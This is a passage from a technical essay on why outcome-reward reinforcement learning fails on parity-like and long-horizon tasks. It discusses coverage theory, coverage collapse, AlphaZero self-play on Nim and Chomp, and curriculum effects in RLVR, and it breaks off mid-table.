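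In their synthetic experiment, outcome reward made no progress on the hardest problems. Each response was 128 tokens long, with 32 choices for each token. The problems fell into 32 clusters, and on four of them the base model's probability of a correct response was below 10^−12. Training with outcome reward ran for 4,000 steps of 1,024 rollouts, so about half a million rollouts went to the four hard clusters, and the expected number of successes by chance was less than one in a million. The model could improve on these clusters only if training on the other 28 carried over. This was possible in principle, since all clusters shared a rule for how one token influences the next, but it didn't happen.

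### What a process reward changes

With a process reward that reports after each token whether the response is correct so far, difficulty depends on the probability of the least likely correct token, given a correct beginning. Even if the policy guesses blindly, that probability is 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size, regardless of the response's length. In the experiment's setting, a token-by-token search needs on the order of 128 × 32 = 4,096 checks per response, while the number of possible complete responses has 193 digits.

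The same thing happens with parity. Suppose a policy has to write the running parity after each of 15 relevant bits out of 30, and a grader checks every entry. The first entry is a copy of one bit, so there are 30 candidates for it. The second combines the first with one more bit, which leaves 29 candidates. Finding the whole subset this way means testing at most 450 candidates, instead of searching through 155 million subsets.

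Both examples assume a grader that already has the correct path. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume accurate process rewards and leave open how to learn them. In mathematics or programming, where many paths lead to a correct answer, a grader that accepts only one would reject valid solutions.

### Coverage

Coverage, the probability that the base model already gives to correct complete answers, has a more general definition. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, compare a pretrained model π̂ with a reference distribution π of good responses. Their coverage profile is

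Cov_M = the probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ M

for a random problem x and a response y drawn from π. It measures how often the model gives a good response less than about 1/M of the probability that it has under the reference, so a low value is good. If every problem has one correct response and the reference always produces it, Cov_M is the share of problems on which the model's success rate is at most 1/M. The likelihood quantile describes the same curve with the axes exchanged.

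Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-M sampling, in which a grader picks the best of M responses. For reinforcement learning methods like GRPO, they write only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary".

The loss that developers track during pretraining is a poor substitute for coverage. It is an average of the negative logarithm of the model's probabilities, while coverage depends on the worst cases. Consider two models that each face problems with one correct response:

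| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct response | 0.1 on every problem | 0.9 on 90% of problems, 0.000001 on the rest |
| Average loss | 2.30 | 1.48 |
| Problems solved within 100 samples | almost 100% | 90% |

Model B has lower loss but worse coverage. In a graph-reasoning experiment by Chen, Huang and colleagues, coverage sometimes got worse during training even as the model's divergence from the data distribution (its loss minus the unavoidable part) kept falling.

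The opposite error is also possible. In the same experiment, the coverage that the models finally reached didn't depend on response length, even though total loss tends to grow with length, which would suggest that long answers are hopeless. One reason loss and coverage can differ is that a model may give probability zero to a rare continuation it has never seen. This makes its expected loss infinite, but affects the coverage profile only as often as the continuation occurs.

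Training can still fail when coverage is good. A policy that guesses at parities gives every correct answer a probability of ½, but its policy gradient is almost zero.

### Losing coverage during training

Training can destroy the coverage it depends on, even when the average gradient is large at the start. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this coverage collapse in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They measure response coverage as the expected number of samples needed to see an optimal response, so here too a lower number is better. They construct a problem where this number starts at 6, but REINFORCE still takes exponentially long to get close to the best possible reward.

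The problem has a single prompt. The best response earns a reward of 1 and starts with probability 1/6. A runner-up earns 1 − 3ε and starts with probability 1/3, and many useless responses with reward 0 share the remaining half. REINFORCE changes the score of each response by

(its probability) × (its reward − the average reward)

For ε = 0.01, the average reward starts at 0.49. With both increases multiplied by the learning rate, the best response's score initially rises by 1/6 × 0.51 = 0.085 and the runner-up's by 1/3 × 0.48 = 0.16. The runner-up's score rises almost twice as fast because the policy already produces it twice as often. As the useless responses disappear, the average reward keeps rising, but the runner-up takes nearly all the probability and the best response becomes so rare that its updates are negligible.

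The proof uses exact gradients, so sampling noise doesn't cause the collapse. A penalty for drifting from the base model doesn't prevent it. The penalty has to be weak enough to let the policy improve, and it has no noticeable effect until the best response is already extremely rare.

At ε = 0.0001, the theorem implies that the expected number of samples needed to see the best response rises from 6 to more than ten billion, and that training takes at least 57 billion steps to come within 0.0001 of the maximum reward and stay there. But the second-best response earns 0.9997, so the stalled policy loses only about 0.0003 in reward. In a run with a larger gap, where the second-best response earned 0.8 and the best response started with probability 1/16, REINFORCE was slow but did reach a reward of 0.99, after 7,364 steps.

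The construction also depends on partial credit. With one prompt and a 0/1 reward, the expected reward is the probability of a correct response, so one can't rise while the other falls. Across many prompts that share weights, the average reward could rise while performance on some prompts gets worse, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. The theorem is most relevant to graded rewards, such as the share of software tests a program passes, when a nearly correct solution is much easier to find than a correct one.

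Huang and colleagues also propose penalising drift from a recent copy of the policy instead of the original base model, and replacing the copy at regular intervals. A strong penalty can then keep each stage of training close to a policy with good coverage while the successive copies move towards the optimum. In the run with the larger gap, replacing the copy every 100 steps cut the time to 2,911 steps, and replacing it every 10 steps cut it to 520. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of steps grows only polynomially with the initial coverage and with 1/ε for policies that, like Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's, train only a final layer over fixed features. They treat each response as a single unit and expect that richer networks may bring difficulties that this analysis leaves out.

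### When outcome data are nearly as good as process data

Other theorems seem to contradict the base model barrier. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, outcome data are almost as good as step-by-step grades. Earlier experiments had encouraged the natural expectation that grading each step would be far more informative than a single score. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), for example, a grader trained on step labels was better at picking mathematics solutions out of 500 candidates than one trained only on final answers.

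They assume that the total reward of an attempt is the sum of rewards for its steps, and that the learner has a set of recorded attempts with only the totals. The learner looks for the step rewards whose sums fit the recorded totals best, fills them in, and then runs any method designed for process rewards. For attempts of H steps, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most of the order

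H^(3/2) · √(C · log(R/δ) / D)

where D is the number of recorded attempts, R the number of candidate reward functions and δ the permitted chance of failure. C is the state-action coverage coefficient. It compares how often the policy takes a given action in a given situation with how often the recorded attempts do so, and takes the largest such ratio.

C compares single steps rather than complete attempts, which is surprising because errors in the estimated step rewards could seemingly cancel in the recorded totals and then reappear under a new policy. Jia and colleagues show that this can't happen on a large scale. What follows a situation depends only on that situation, not on how the attempt reached it. So if the errors before or after a frequently visited situation varied a lot, the totals would vary too, and the fit would be bad.

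Suppose each recorded attempt consists of 20 random choices between two options, and each right choice adds 1/20 to the total. Any given right choice appears in half of the attempts, so C is 2. A few dozen totals are enough to work out all 20 contributions by solving linear equations, although only about one attempt in a million would get all 20 choices right.

If the reward is instead 1 when all 20 choices are right and 0 otherwise, it can be written as a sum over steps only if the description of the situation includes whether all earlier choices were right. The reward then arrives only with the last choice. A random attempt gets all the earlier choices right and then the last one once in 2^20 tries, so C is about a million, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee for fewer attempts than that.

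When a language model writes text, its situation at each token is everything written so far, so the last situation contains nearly the whole attempt. Jia and colleagues make this point in their analysis of a related training method, where they note that state-action coverage at the token level "essentially reduces to trajectory-level" coverage. The theorem is more helpful for tasks like robot control, where many different histories lead to the same situation. For text, its condition in effect requires that the recorded attempts already include good complete answers reasonably often, which they don't beyond the base model barrier.

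*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to a learner that collects its own attempts. The number of attempts it needs grows as C_cov · H³/ε², where C_cov is the coverage coefficient for the best possible choice of data. This is within a factor of about H of a comparable guarantee for process rewards. But if the policies can write any text, C_cov is V^N, because no distribution can give every one of the V^N complete responses a probability above 1/V^N.

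The near-equivalence also fails for some very short tasks. Chen, Jia and colleagues construct a two-step problem whose rewards follow a simple formula with d unknown parameters. A learner needs about d²/ε² attempts if it sees the reward after each step, but a number exponential in d if it sees only the total. The total obscures the formula, and learning from the total is as hard as finding a hidden direction in d-dimensional space when the reward can be flat over most directions.

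The positive results and the barrier also measure different quantities. Jia and colleagues count the attempts needed to estimate the reward, and assume a method for then finding a good policy. The main algorithm of Chen, Jia and colleagues also uses few attempts, but each round requires an optimisation that they acknowledge is computationally inefficient. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu count every response the learner checks, and a check against a learned copy of the reward counts the same as a check against the real reward. They describe their barrier as computational rather than statistical.

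Suppose a lock has a 20-digit combination, and the program that checks it is public but written so that reading it gives no clue to the right digits. Anyone can compute the reward for any combination, so nobody needs more data about it, but opening the lock may still take up to 10^20 tries. No algorithm opens the lock quickly without a hint about the combination, whereas Gaussian elimination would solve clean parity from about forty graded answers.

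## Why did self-play fail to master Nim?

Nim is a two-player game in which perfect play depends on parity, so it can test whether the limits above matter to a complete learning system. The game starts with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is impartial, meaning that both players have the same moves available in every position, unlike in chess, where White can't move Black's pieces.

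The logician Harvey Friedman proposed Nim as a test for AI in a message quoted in *AI Challenge* (Mossakowski, 2017). He wanted to know whether a program given the rules but not the winning strategy could discover how to play perfectly. In *Regarding Deep Learning/NIM* (2022), he later suggested starting with a few small heaps and adding more, to see how far the program would keep finding the strategy. Zhou and Riis ran roughly this experiment in *Impartial Games* (2022; final version in *Machine Learning*, 2026), using self-play, in which a system trains on games against itself.

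### The winning strategy

To find out who is winning, a player writes the heap sizes in binary and adds them without carrying. The result is the nim-sum. Take the heaps [1, 3, 5, 5, 9], labelled a to e:

| Heap | Counters | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| e | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
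| Nim-sum | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each digit of the nim-sum is the parity of its column. If the nim-sum is zero, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise that player can win by moving to a position with nim-sum zero.

A move changes only one heap, so it changes at least one column, and a nim-sum of zero can't stay zero. If the nim-sum is a nonzero number s, at least one heap has a 1 in the column of s's leading digit. Let h be the size of that heap. Replacing h with h ⊕ s, the nim-sum of h and s, turns that 1 into a 0. This makes the heap smaller, so the move is legal, and the new nim-sum is zero. The empty board has nim-sum zero, so a player who always leaves zero eventually takes the last counter.

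In the example s is 11. The formula would turn the heap of 1 into 10, the 3 into 8 and each 5 into 14, none of which is legal. It turns the 9 into 2, so the only winning move is to take 7 counters from heap e, or e7 for short.

As with parity, a player who sees only part of the position learns almost nothing about who is winning. In the game that starts from [1, 3, 5, 7, 9], the nim-sum of the first four heaps is always between 0 and 7, and the player to move is lost only if the last heap has exactly that size. A player who can't see the last heap, and considers its ten possible sizes equally likely, will estimate a 10% chance that the position is lost, whatever the other four heaps contain.

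The Sprague–Grundy theorem extends the strategy to every finite impartial game in which the player who makes the last move wins. It gives each position a Grundy number, the smallest non-negative integer that isn't the Grundy number of any position reachable in one move. The position behaves like a Nim heap of that size, and it is lost for the player to move if the number is zero. For example, in a game with one heap where each player may take only one or two counters, an empty heap has Grundy number 0, a heap of one has 1, and a heap of two has 2. A heap of three can be reduced only to two or one, which have numbers 2 and 1, so its number is 0 and it is lost. The pattern repeats, so every multiple of three is lost.

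Zhou and Riis conclude from the Sprague-Grundy theorem that difficulties with Nim extend to impartial games in general, but this doesn't follow. Each position in such a game is equivalent to a Nim heap, but finding that heap may be trivial, as in the one-heap game, or so hard that no efficient algorithm is known, as in the game of Geography.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2018, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go with no knowledge except the rules. Its policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability. Its value network estimates who will win, on a scale from −1 to +1. A tree search uses both networks to explore possible continuations.

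The search consists of many simulations. Each one starts at the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't yet examined, which the value network evaluates. At every step the search picks the move a with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the move's average evaluation so far, P(a) is its probability under the policy network, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total over all moves. The factor c controls how much the search explores. With c = 1 and after 100 simulations, an untried move gets a bonus of 5 if the policy network gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.01 if the probability is 0.001. The search therefore neglects moves with very low probabilities under the policy network, unless an early evaluation is favorable.

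The program plays games against itself in this way and trains on the results. The policy network learns to imitate the search by predicting the share of simulations that each move received. The value network learns from outcome reward. Each position gets the label +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, so a blunder near the end can reverse the labels of an entire game.

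Self-play training works when the networks and the search improve each other. Positions near the end of the game are easy to evaluate, and once the value network gets them right, the search chooses better moves slightly earlier. Game outcomes then become more reliable, and the value network can learn to evaluate earlier positions. The only outside information is the results of finished games, so training depends on how well the networks generalise from the positions they have seen.

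### Five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis wrote their own version of AlphaZero for Nim with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, then added a heap of 11, and then one of 13. The program's two networks shared a layer of 128 LSTM (long short-term memory) units, which read the input one element at a time and update an internal memory. The input had a 1 for each counter still on the board, a 0 for each counter already taken, and a separator between heaps.

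They tested the value network on all positions of the five-heap game and on 10,000 random positions of each larger game. The last column shows how often a program that always answered "the player to move wins" would be right if all positions counted equally.

| Heaps | Positions | Simulations per move | Value network's accuracy | Always answering "win" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% | 90% |
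| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | above 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | near 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis treat 50% as the score of random guessing and 90% as a sign of success. But only 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions have nim-sum zero, so a network that called every position won would also score 90%, and the figure doesn't show that theirs learned anything about Nim. Individual positions give better evidence. From the five-heap opening, the network rated the winning move, e9, at 0.97 and a losing one at −0.89, so it could distinguish at least some won positions from lost ones. With seven heaps, it rated every opening move near zero.

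The policy network's results don't have this problem. Its highest-probability move was right far more often than a random move in the five-heap game, but hardly more often in the seven-heap game.

Self-play left serious gaps even with five heaps. In the position [1, 3, 5, 5, 9], the policy network gave 97.4% of its probability to taking 8 counters from the last heap, which loses. The winning move is to take 7 from that heap, but the search hadn't settled on it after more than 4 million simulations. The printed percentages imply that the search tried this move once in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in all. The five-heap game has only 3,840 positions, so a program working backwards from the empty board could solve it with far less computation.

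Zhou and Riis blame the policy network's overconfidence, and point out that the value network correctly rated the policy network's favoured move at −0.99. But the value network probably made a mistake too, because a single favourable evaluation of the position after e7 would have brought the search back to e7, unless another move looked at least as good.

Search can correct a bad policy when the evaluations are sound. In the six-heap position [1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 10], the four moves that the policy network rates highest all lose. The only winning move is to take the whole heap of 10, and the search tried it just three times in its first 1,024 simulations. That move's share of the simulations rose to more than half after 65,536 and to 99% after 4 million. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, recovered even faster in a chess position that Zhou and Riis constructed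 to imitate a small Nim-like game. Its policy network assigned a losing move a probability of 50.4%, but its value network estimated a 90.3% chance of winning after the right move, and the search switched to that move after examining three positions.

For the seven-heap opening, [1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13], Zhou and Riis list three winning moves: e7, f7 and g11. The first is an error, because taking 7 counters from heap e leaves a nim-sum of 4 and loses. The opening's nim-sum is 15, and 9 ⊕ 15 = 6, so the winning move in that heap is e3, which takes 3 counters and leaves 6. The other two moves do win, but after 4 million simulations they accounted for only 1.15% and 0.65% of the search. An even split among the 49 legal moves would give each about 2%. The paper doesn't give the figure for e3.

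### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the standard starting position against any opponent. An expert finds an optimal move in every position that can legally arise.

They illustrate the difference between a champion and an expert with a game that has one heap of two counters and many single counters, say 100. The first player wins by taking both counters from the heap of two. After that, every move removes one single counter and nobody has a real choice, so a champion needs to know only the opening move. An expert must also handle positions where the heap of two remains but some single counters are gone. The winning move is to take both counters from the heap if the number of single counters left is even, and one if it is odd. This is the parity problem, and a program that always opens correctly is under little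 pressure to learn it.

Zhou and Riis measured progress towards champion level with Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess, calculated from games against earlier versions of the same program. The rating rose quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six, and with seven it levelled off after about 420 training iterations. A program can beat earlier versions of itself without being a champion, and the seven-heap program didn't meet Zhou and Riis's definition of one because it couldn't identify a winning first move.

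### What the controls rule out

Two further experiments, both with five heaps, were meant to isolate the cause. In one, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables that store a separate entry for each position. The policy table reached about 80% accuracy after 500 iterations, roughly twice the policy network's score. This is good evidence that self-play and search produced usable training targets and that the network failed to learn from them. (The value table did no better than the value network, and neither beat the constant answer "win".)

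The result doesn't carry over to seven heaps. Tabular learning provides no information about unvisited positions, and seven heaps have 168 times as many positions as five. If each iteration used 100 games, as the paper's description suggests, and a game lasted about 16 moves, then 500 iterations covered some 800,000 positions, including repeats. That is an average of about 1.2 visits for each of the 645,120 possible positions, compared with about 130 for five heaps at ten moves per game.

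The second control was a partisan version of Nim, in which one player could take counters only from heaps a, c and e, and the other only from b and d. The best strategy is to take one counter each time, so as not to run out of moves, and the policy network learned this within ten iterations. Zhou and Riis conclude that parity was the obstacle in ordinary Nim. But taking one counter is right in every position, so the network could play perfectly without using the heap sizes. The experiment does show that the code and training procedure work. A more informative control would be a game whose best move depends on all the heaps in some way other than parity.

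The main experiment was also small. It used one type of network, and Zhou and Riis report that adding LSTM layers often made training unstable. The searches ran on eight processors, and the seven-heap run, including the rating games, took about 200 compute-hours. Each search ran 100 simulations, only about two per move in the opening, when there are up to 49 legal moves. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they didn't explore all the possible settings, and write that they wanted to diagnose the difficulty rather than prove that AlphaZero can't master Nim.

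### Riis's explanation from circuit complexity

Riis (2024), in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, gives a theoretical reason for the failure, based on a class of circuits called AC⁰. These circuits consist of AND, OR and NOT gates. A gate may have any number of inputs, but as the input to the circuit gets longer, the number of layers must stay fixed and the number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that these circuits cannot compute parity.

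Riis considers networks with a fixed number of layers whose weights and thresholds come from a fixed, finite list. Suppose a unit has whole-number weights, inputs of 0 or 1, and a threshold of 3. It switches on exactly when some group of at most three active inputs has weights that add up to 3 or more. A circuit can check every such group with an AND gate and combine the results with an OR gate. Replacing each unit in this way turns the network into an AC⁰ circuit, so these networks can't compute the nim-sum for boards of every size.

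The proof is sound, but it doesn't explain the seven-heap result. It assumes that thresholds can't grow with the board, so on a large enough board a unit can't even detect whether more than half of its inputs are on. Real networks can easily represent a threshold of 49, the number of counters in the seven-heap game. The theorem also limits recurrent networks to a fixed number of steps, whereas Zhou and Riis's LSTM took more steps on longer inputs.

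Riis adds that no polynomial-time tree search can make up for the network's weakness. The proof is only a sketch, and one step is doubtful because it turns the network and the search together into a circuit with a fixed number of layers, although the number of search steps can grow with the board.

### Showing the network the previous position

As a remedy, Riis also proposes giving the network the previous position as well as the current one. Suppose a player has just taken 7 counters from [1, 3, 5, 5, 9], leaving [1, 3, 5, 5, 2] with nim-sum zero. The opponent now removes the heap of 3. Only one heap has changed since the nim-sum was zero, so the new nim-sum is that heap's old size ⊕ its new size, or 3 ⊕ 0 = 3. The player can restore zero by reducing the heap of 2 to 2 ⊕ 3 = 1, which leaves [1, 0, 5, 5, 1]. Comparing the two positions lets the player find the nim-sum from the changed heap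 alone, without computing a parity over the whole board.

Riis tested this with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. Each of a million examples began with a nim-sum of zero and one random move. The network had to find a winning reply, and it learned from a list of all the correct replies, not from the results of games. A network that saw only the current position was right about 8% of the time throughout training. A network that also saw the previous position reached 54% after 23 passes through the data and more than 99.99% by the end. In games, versions of the two-position network saved at various stages of training beat versions of the one-position network 59.6% of the time without search and 79.5% of the time with 200 simulations per move.

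The 8% result is more revealing than the theorem, because the network was large enough to represent the strategy. Apart from a normalisation step, the zigzag construction for parity needs 21 units for each of the four digits of the nim-sum, or 84 in all. Another 80 units can pass on the digits of the heaps, and a second layer of 164 units can then combine them into a move. Riis's network had two layers of 256 units. It was trained on perfect labels and didn't need to explore, yet gradient descent didn't find the rule. This looks like the averaging failure that makes parity hard.

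The remedy works only if the previous position had nim-sum zero, though, so it doesn't help with the first move or after the player's own mistake. In the seven-heap game, only 6.4% of positions have nim-sum zero, and a program that begins with random moves will seldom leave its opponent in one of them. Riis describes a scheme in which the program would learn from wins and losses against a nearly perfect teacher, but notes that even this is hard to get started.

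### Chomp and Connect Four

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tried the same remedy on Chomp, another impartial game. Players take turns choosing a square from a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned square in the top left corner loses. Kong and colleagues also tested Connect Four, which isn't impartial. Perfect solvers exist for both games, so every move can be checked.

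The experiment compared standard AlphaZero with a version that saw the three most recent positions and a version that received extra supervision from a perfect player. The third version's loss included an extra term that rewarded the policy network for giving high probability to the perfect player's moves. Each version played 60 full games after training. The percentages for Chomp include only positions in which a winning move exists.

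| Game | Version | Optimal moves in full games | Games without a mistake | Optimal moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10 | Standard | 61% | 0 | 50% |
| | Three positions | 48% | 0 | 18% |
| | Perfect player | 95% | 34 | 100% |
| Chomp 10×11 | Standard | 47% | 0 | 40% |
| | Three positions | 46% | 0 | 29% |
| | Perfect player | 100% | 60 | 83% |
| Connect Four | Standard | 79% | 0 | 59% |
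| | Perfect player | 85% | 0 | 77% |

Extra positions didn't help at Chomp. Kong and colleagues explain that a single move can remove a large block of squares and that, unlike in Nim, comparing the board before and after the move doesn't reveal a simple reply. Supervision from a perfect player mostly closed the gap, but this isn't learning from outcomes. On the 10×11 board, the supervised agent played perfectly from the opening but made mistakes in 6 of 35 random positions, so it was roughly a champion but not an expert.

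Standard AlphaZero did play perfectly in the printed games on square boards of 9×9 and 10×10. It first took the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, leaving an L with two equal arms. Whenever its opponent shortened one arm, it shortened the other to match. An impartial game with a strategy this simple can therefore be easy to win from the start. Rectangular boards have no such shortcut. Only two of the 90 opening moves win on the 9×10 board, and only one of 110 wins on the 10×11. The standard program got the first move wrong in all 120 games on these boards.

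Standard AlphaZero also fell short in Connect Four after 20 rounds of 700 games, which makes it harder to attribute every mistake to parity. The Chomp programs trained for only ten rounds, and Kong and colleagues didn't test whether more training would have eliminated the shortfall.

### Representation, noisy labels or exploration?

Zhou and Riis call the problem a "representational bottleneck", but the evidence doesn't show that their networks were unable to represent the strategy. In *NIM/Deep Learning*, Shipman (2017) replies to a message describing an early test by John Schulman, a deep learning specialist. Schulman trained two kinds of network directly on the nim-sum, and both learned it for up to ten heaps of at most 31 counters. He expected self-play to need a huge number of samples but saw no fundamental reason it wouldn't work. Shipman objected that giving the network heap sizes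 in binary was cheating. Binary input does make the task easier, because it already contains the columns of the nim-sum.

Noisy labels are a plausible cause. The eventual winner and loser alternate turns, so about half of the positions in a game are labeled "won". But in the seven-heap game, the player to move can force a win from almost 94% of positions. If early, nearly random games visit positions in about that proportion, at least 44% of the labels are wrong.

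Zhou and Riis (2023), in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels*, simulated the effect of such errors. They trained LSTMs on the parity of bit strings with some labels wrong, and reduced the share of wrong labels to zero as the network's accuracy approached 100%. With 20 bits, the network could still learn when 45% of labels were wrong at the start. With 100 bits, it could not learn when more than 5% were wrong. The seven-heap game has 49 counters, which puts it between these two cases. But the simulated errors were random, whereas in self-play the labels near the end of a game tend to become correct first, which gives the program somewhere to start. The same process works in chess and Go despite noisy labels.

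Kong and colleagues looked for wrong labels in games that their trained programs played. On the 9×10 Chomp board, players of the standard version went on to win from only 15 of 487 lost positions. Labels are also wrong when a player loses from a winning position. The games contained 1,287 positions, 800 of them winning, and the eventual winner was to move in at most half of the 1,287. At least 172 winning positions must therefore have ended in a loss, so at least 187 outcomes, or about 15%, were misleading. The same calculation also gives a minimum of about 15% for the version with a perfect player, although that version chose much better moves. Bad outcome labels do little harm to a policy that learns the right moves directly.

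Too little exploration could also explain much of the failure. Two simulations per opening move are very few when the value network can't yet distinguish good moves from bad. In the printed 9×10 game, standard AlphaZero made its last mistake on the ninth move. We would expect this if learning spreads backwards from the endgame and training stopped before it reached the opening.

With 20 heaps and a single position as input, exploration and noise can't fully explain the failure, because Riis's network failed even when neither was a factor. With seven heaps, the cause is still unknown. One could test this directly by training Zhou and Riis's LSTM on seven-heap positions with correct labels and the same unary input. If it learned the strategy, the problem would be the data from self-play. If it failed, better games alone wouldn't be enough.

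## Which features of a task let outcome reward work?

Outcome reward fails on hidden parities and on long blind searches, but DeepSeek's model learned competition mathematics from it, which also takes many steps. Length alone therefore doesn't determine whether outcome reward works. Long tasks become learnable when the training set includes short versions that need the same method, when a partly correct solution already raises the chance of success, or when something makes the first reward likely enough to occur during training.

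### Easy instances that need the same method

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task called chain identification. The prompt lists, in arbitrary order, the arrows of two separate chains with n points each, and names a starting point. For example, the arrows 6→4, 7→1, 8→2, 1→5, 3→7 and 2→6 form the chains 3→7→1→5 and 8→2→6→4. If the starting point is 7, the answer is 5, the end of its chain. The model writes one point at a time until it writes the end point of either chain, which counts as its answer. The reward is 1 for the right end point and 0 for the wrong one, so a model that writes points at random is right about half the time.

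A transformer that has to answer immediately can't solve this task for long chains, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. With a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, it can compute only what fixed-depth circuits with counting gates can compute. If such circuits could follow chains of any length, they could also work out the result of a long sequence of shuffles of five objects, which the conjecture rules out. Letting the transformer write a fixed number of steps before answering doesn't help. But if it can write as many steps as the chain requires, a single layer is enough. At each step, it finds the arrow leaving the current point and writes where that arrow leads.

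Outcome reward doesn't favour this direct route over others. Ran-Milo and colleagues construct a policy that mostly steps backwards but almost never leaves the right chain, so it reaches the right end after a very long walk. This policy still earns nearly full reward, because the reward depends only on the last point.

Whether training finds the direct route depends on what Ran-Milo and colleagues call simplicity mass. The s-simplicity mass of a training distribution is the probability that the starting point is at most s steps from the end of its chain. If chains have 20 points and the starting point is equally likely to be any of the first 19, the 3-simplicity mass is 3/19, or about 16%.

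Suppose a share c of the examples start within s steps of the end, and s and c stay the same as chains get longer. Policy gradient then learns to step forward with probability at least 1 − ε at every point, in training time of order n²/(cε²). The resulting policy works from any starting point, even one further from the end than any in training. The proof also requires all the other examples to be much harder, but Ran-Milo and colleagues consider this requirement an artifact of the proof, and their experiments succeeded without meeting it.

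A second theorem covers the opposite case, in which every example is more than a fixed fraction of n steps from the end. The policy's rollouts then barely change until training has run for a time that grows exponentially with n.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the policy steps forward with probability 0.8 and otherwise jumps to a random point on either chain, after which it is equally likely to reach either end. It succeeds 82% of the time from two steps away (0.64 + 0.36/2) and 50.007% of the time from 40 steps away. Raising the probability of a forward step to 0.81 adds 0.8 percentage points to the success rate from two steps away, but only 0.004 from 40. The policy earns a reward in at least half its attempts at either distance, so the problem with long chains is an averaging failure, as with parity.

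The theorems cover a one-layer network with simplified attention, and they assume it already steps forward more often than backward. In small experiments, Ran-Milo and colleagues kept this type of network but dropped that assumption and started from tiny random weights. Networks still learned chains of 4, 8 and 12 points with at least 99.3% accuracy. One network trained on 12-point chains with starting points at most four steps from the end, then solved every test example, including some that started 11 steps from the end.

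They also trained language models to find the value of one variable from a shuffled list of equations in 15 variables, such as x₅ = x₇ + x₁₄ (mod 2). The Hard-15 training set contained only problems whose longest chain of dependencies was 14 steps, the maximum. Mixed-15 covered lengths from 1 to 14 evenly, and Mixed-10 covered 1 to 9. The last row of the table shows a separate experiment with a small model that had already learned from worked solutions with two to ten arithmetic operations. There, Hard-20 contained only problems with 20 operations, Mixed-20 ranged from 10 to 20, and Mixed-17 from 10 to 17. All tests used problems of the greatest difficulty.

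| Model | Hard only | Mixed, up to the test difficulty | Mixed, below the test difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 52.9% | 96.2% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 50.2% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| 100-million-parameter model (pass@128) | 43.2% | 84.8% | 78.7% |

In the first two rows, training on hard problems alone taught the models next to nothing. A shortage of successes can't be the reason, because every answer is 0 or 1 and guessing scores 50%. With eight rollouts per problem, a guessing policy gets all eight right or all eight wrong less than 1% of the time. But in arithmetic modulo 2, a single slip can flip the answer. If each of 14 steps had a 10% chance of flipping it, the final answer would be right only 52% of the time, compared with 90% for a one-step problem.

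Ran-Milo and colleagues write that generalisation fails entirely without simple examples. This fits the equation problems but is too strong for the small model, which found a correct answer to 43% of the problems within 128 attempts. The "simple" problems in that experiment had at least ten operations, and were easy only in that pretraining had just about covered them.

The language models needed both easy and hard problems, not just varied ones. When Qwen trained on three levels of difficulty, it scored 96.8% with levels 5, 10 and 15, but 52.9% with levels 13, 14 and 15. Training the language models only on very simple problems wasn't enough either.

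Easy problems help only if they exercise the method that the hard ones need. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to decide whether a path connects two points in a random network of 24 arrows. It soon exceeded 80% accuracy when connected points were one to four steps apart, but further tests suggested that it relied on clues such as the number of arrows at each point. Easy Nim positions may have a similar weakness. If the opponent moves first from two equal heaps, a player can win by copying each move in the other heap, so this position gives no practice in computing a nim-sum.

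### Gaps between difficulty levels

Training on a mixture can still stall if the hard problems are much harder than the easy ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program can check the final answer. In the paper's task, the prompt gives a starting state and L operations, which the model must apply in order. The model can already carry out a single operation, so it only has to learn which one comes next.

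Let Δ be roughly the probability of a correct step. The model then reaches the right final state with probability of about Δ^L, and the gradient from problems of length L, after dividing by the length, is proportional to

Δ^L (1 − Δ)

The first factor is tiny while the steps are unreliable, and the second shrinks once the steps are nearly perfect. The table gives the product for three lengths. For simplicity, it uses the same Δ for each, although a longer list of operations makes every step harder.

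| Δ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
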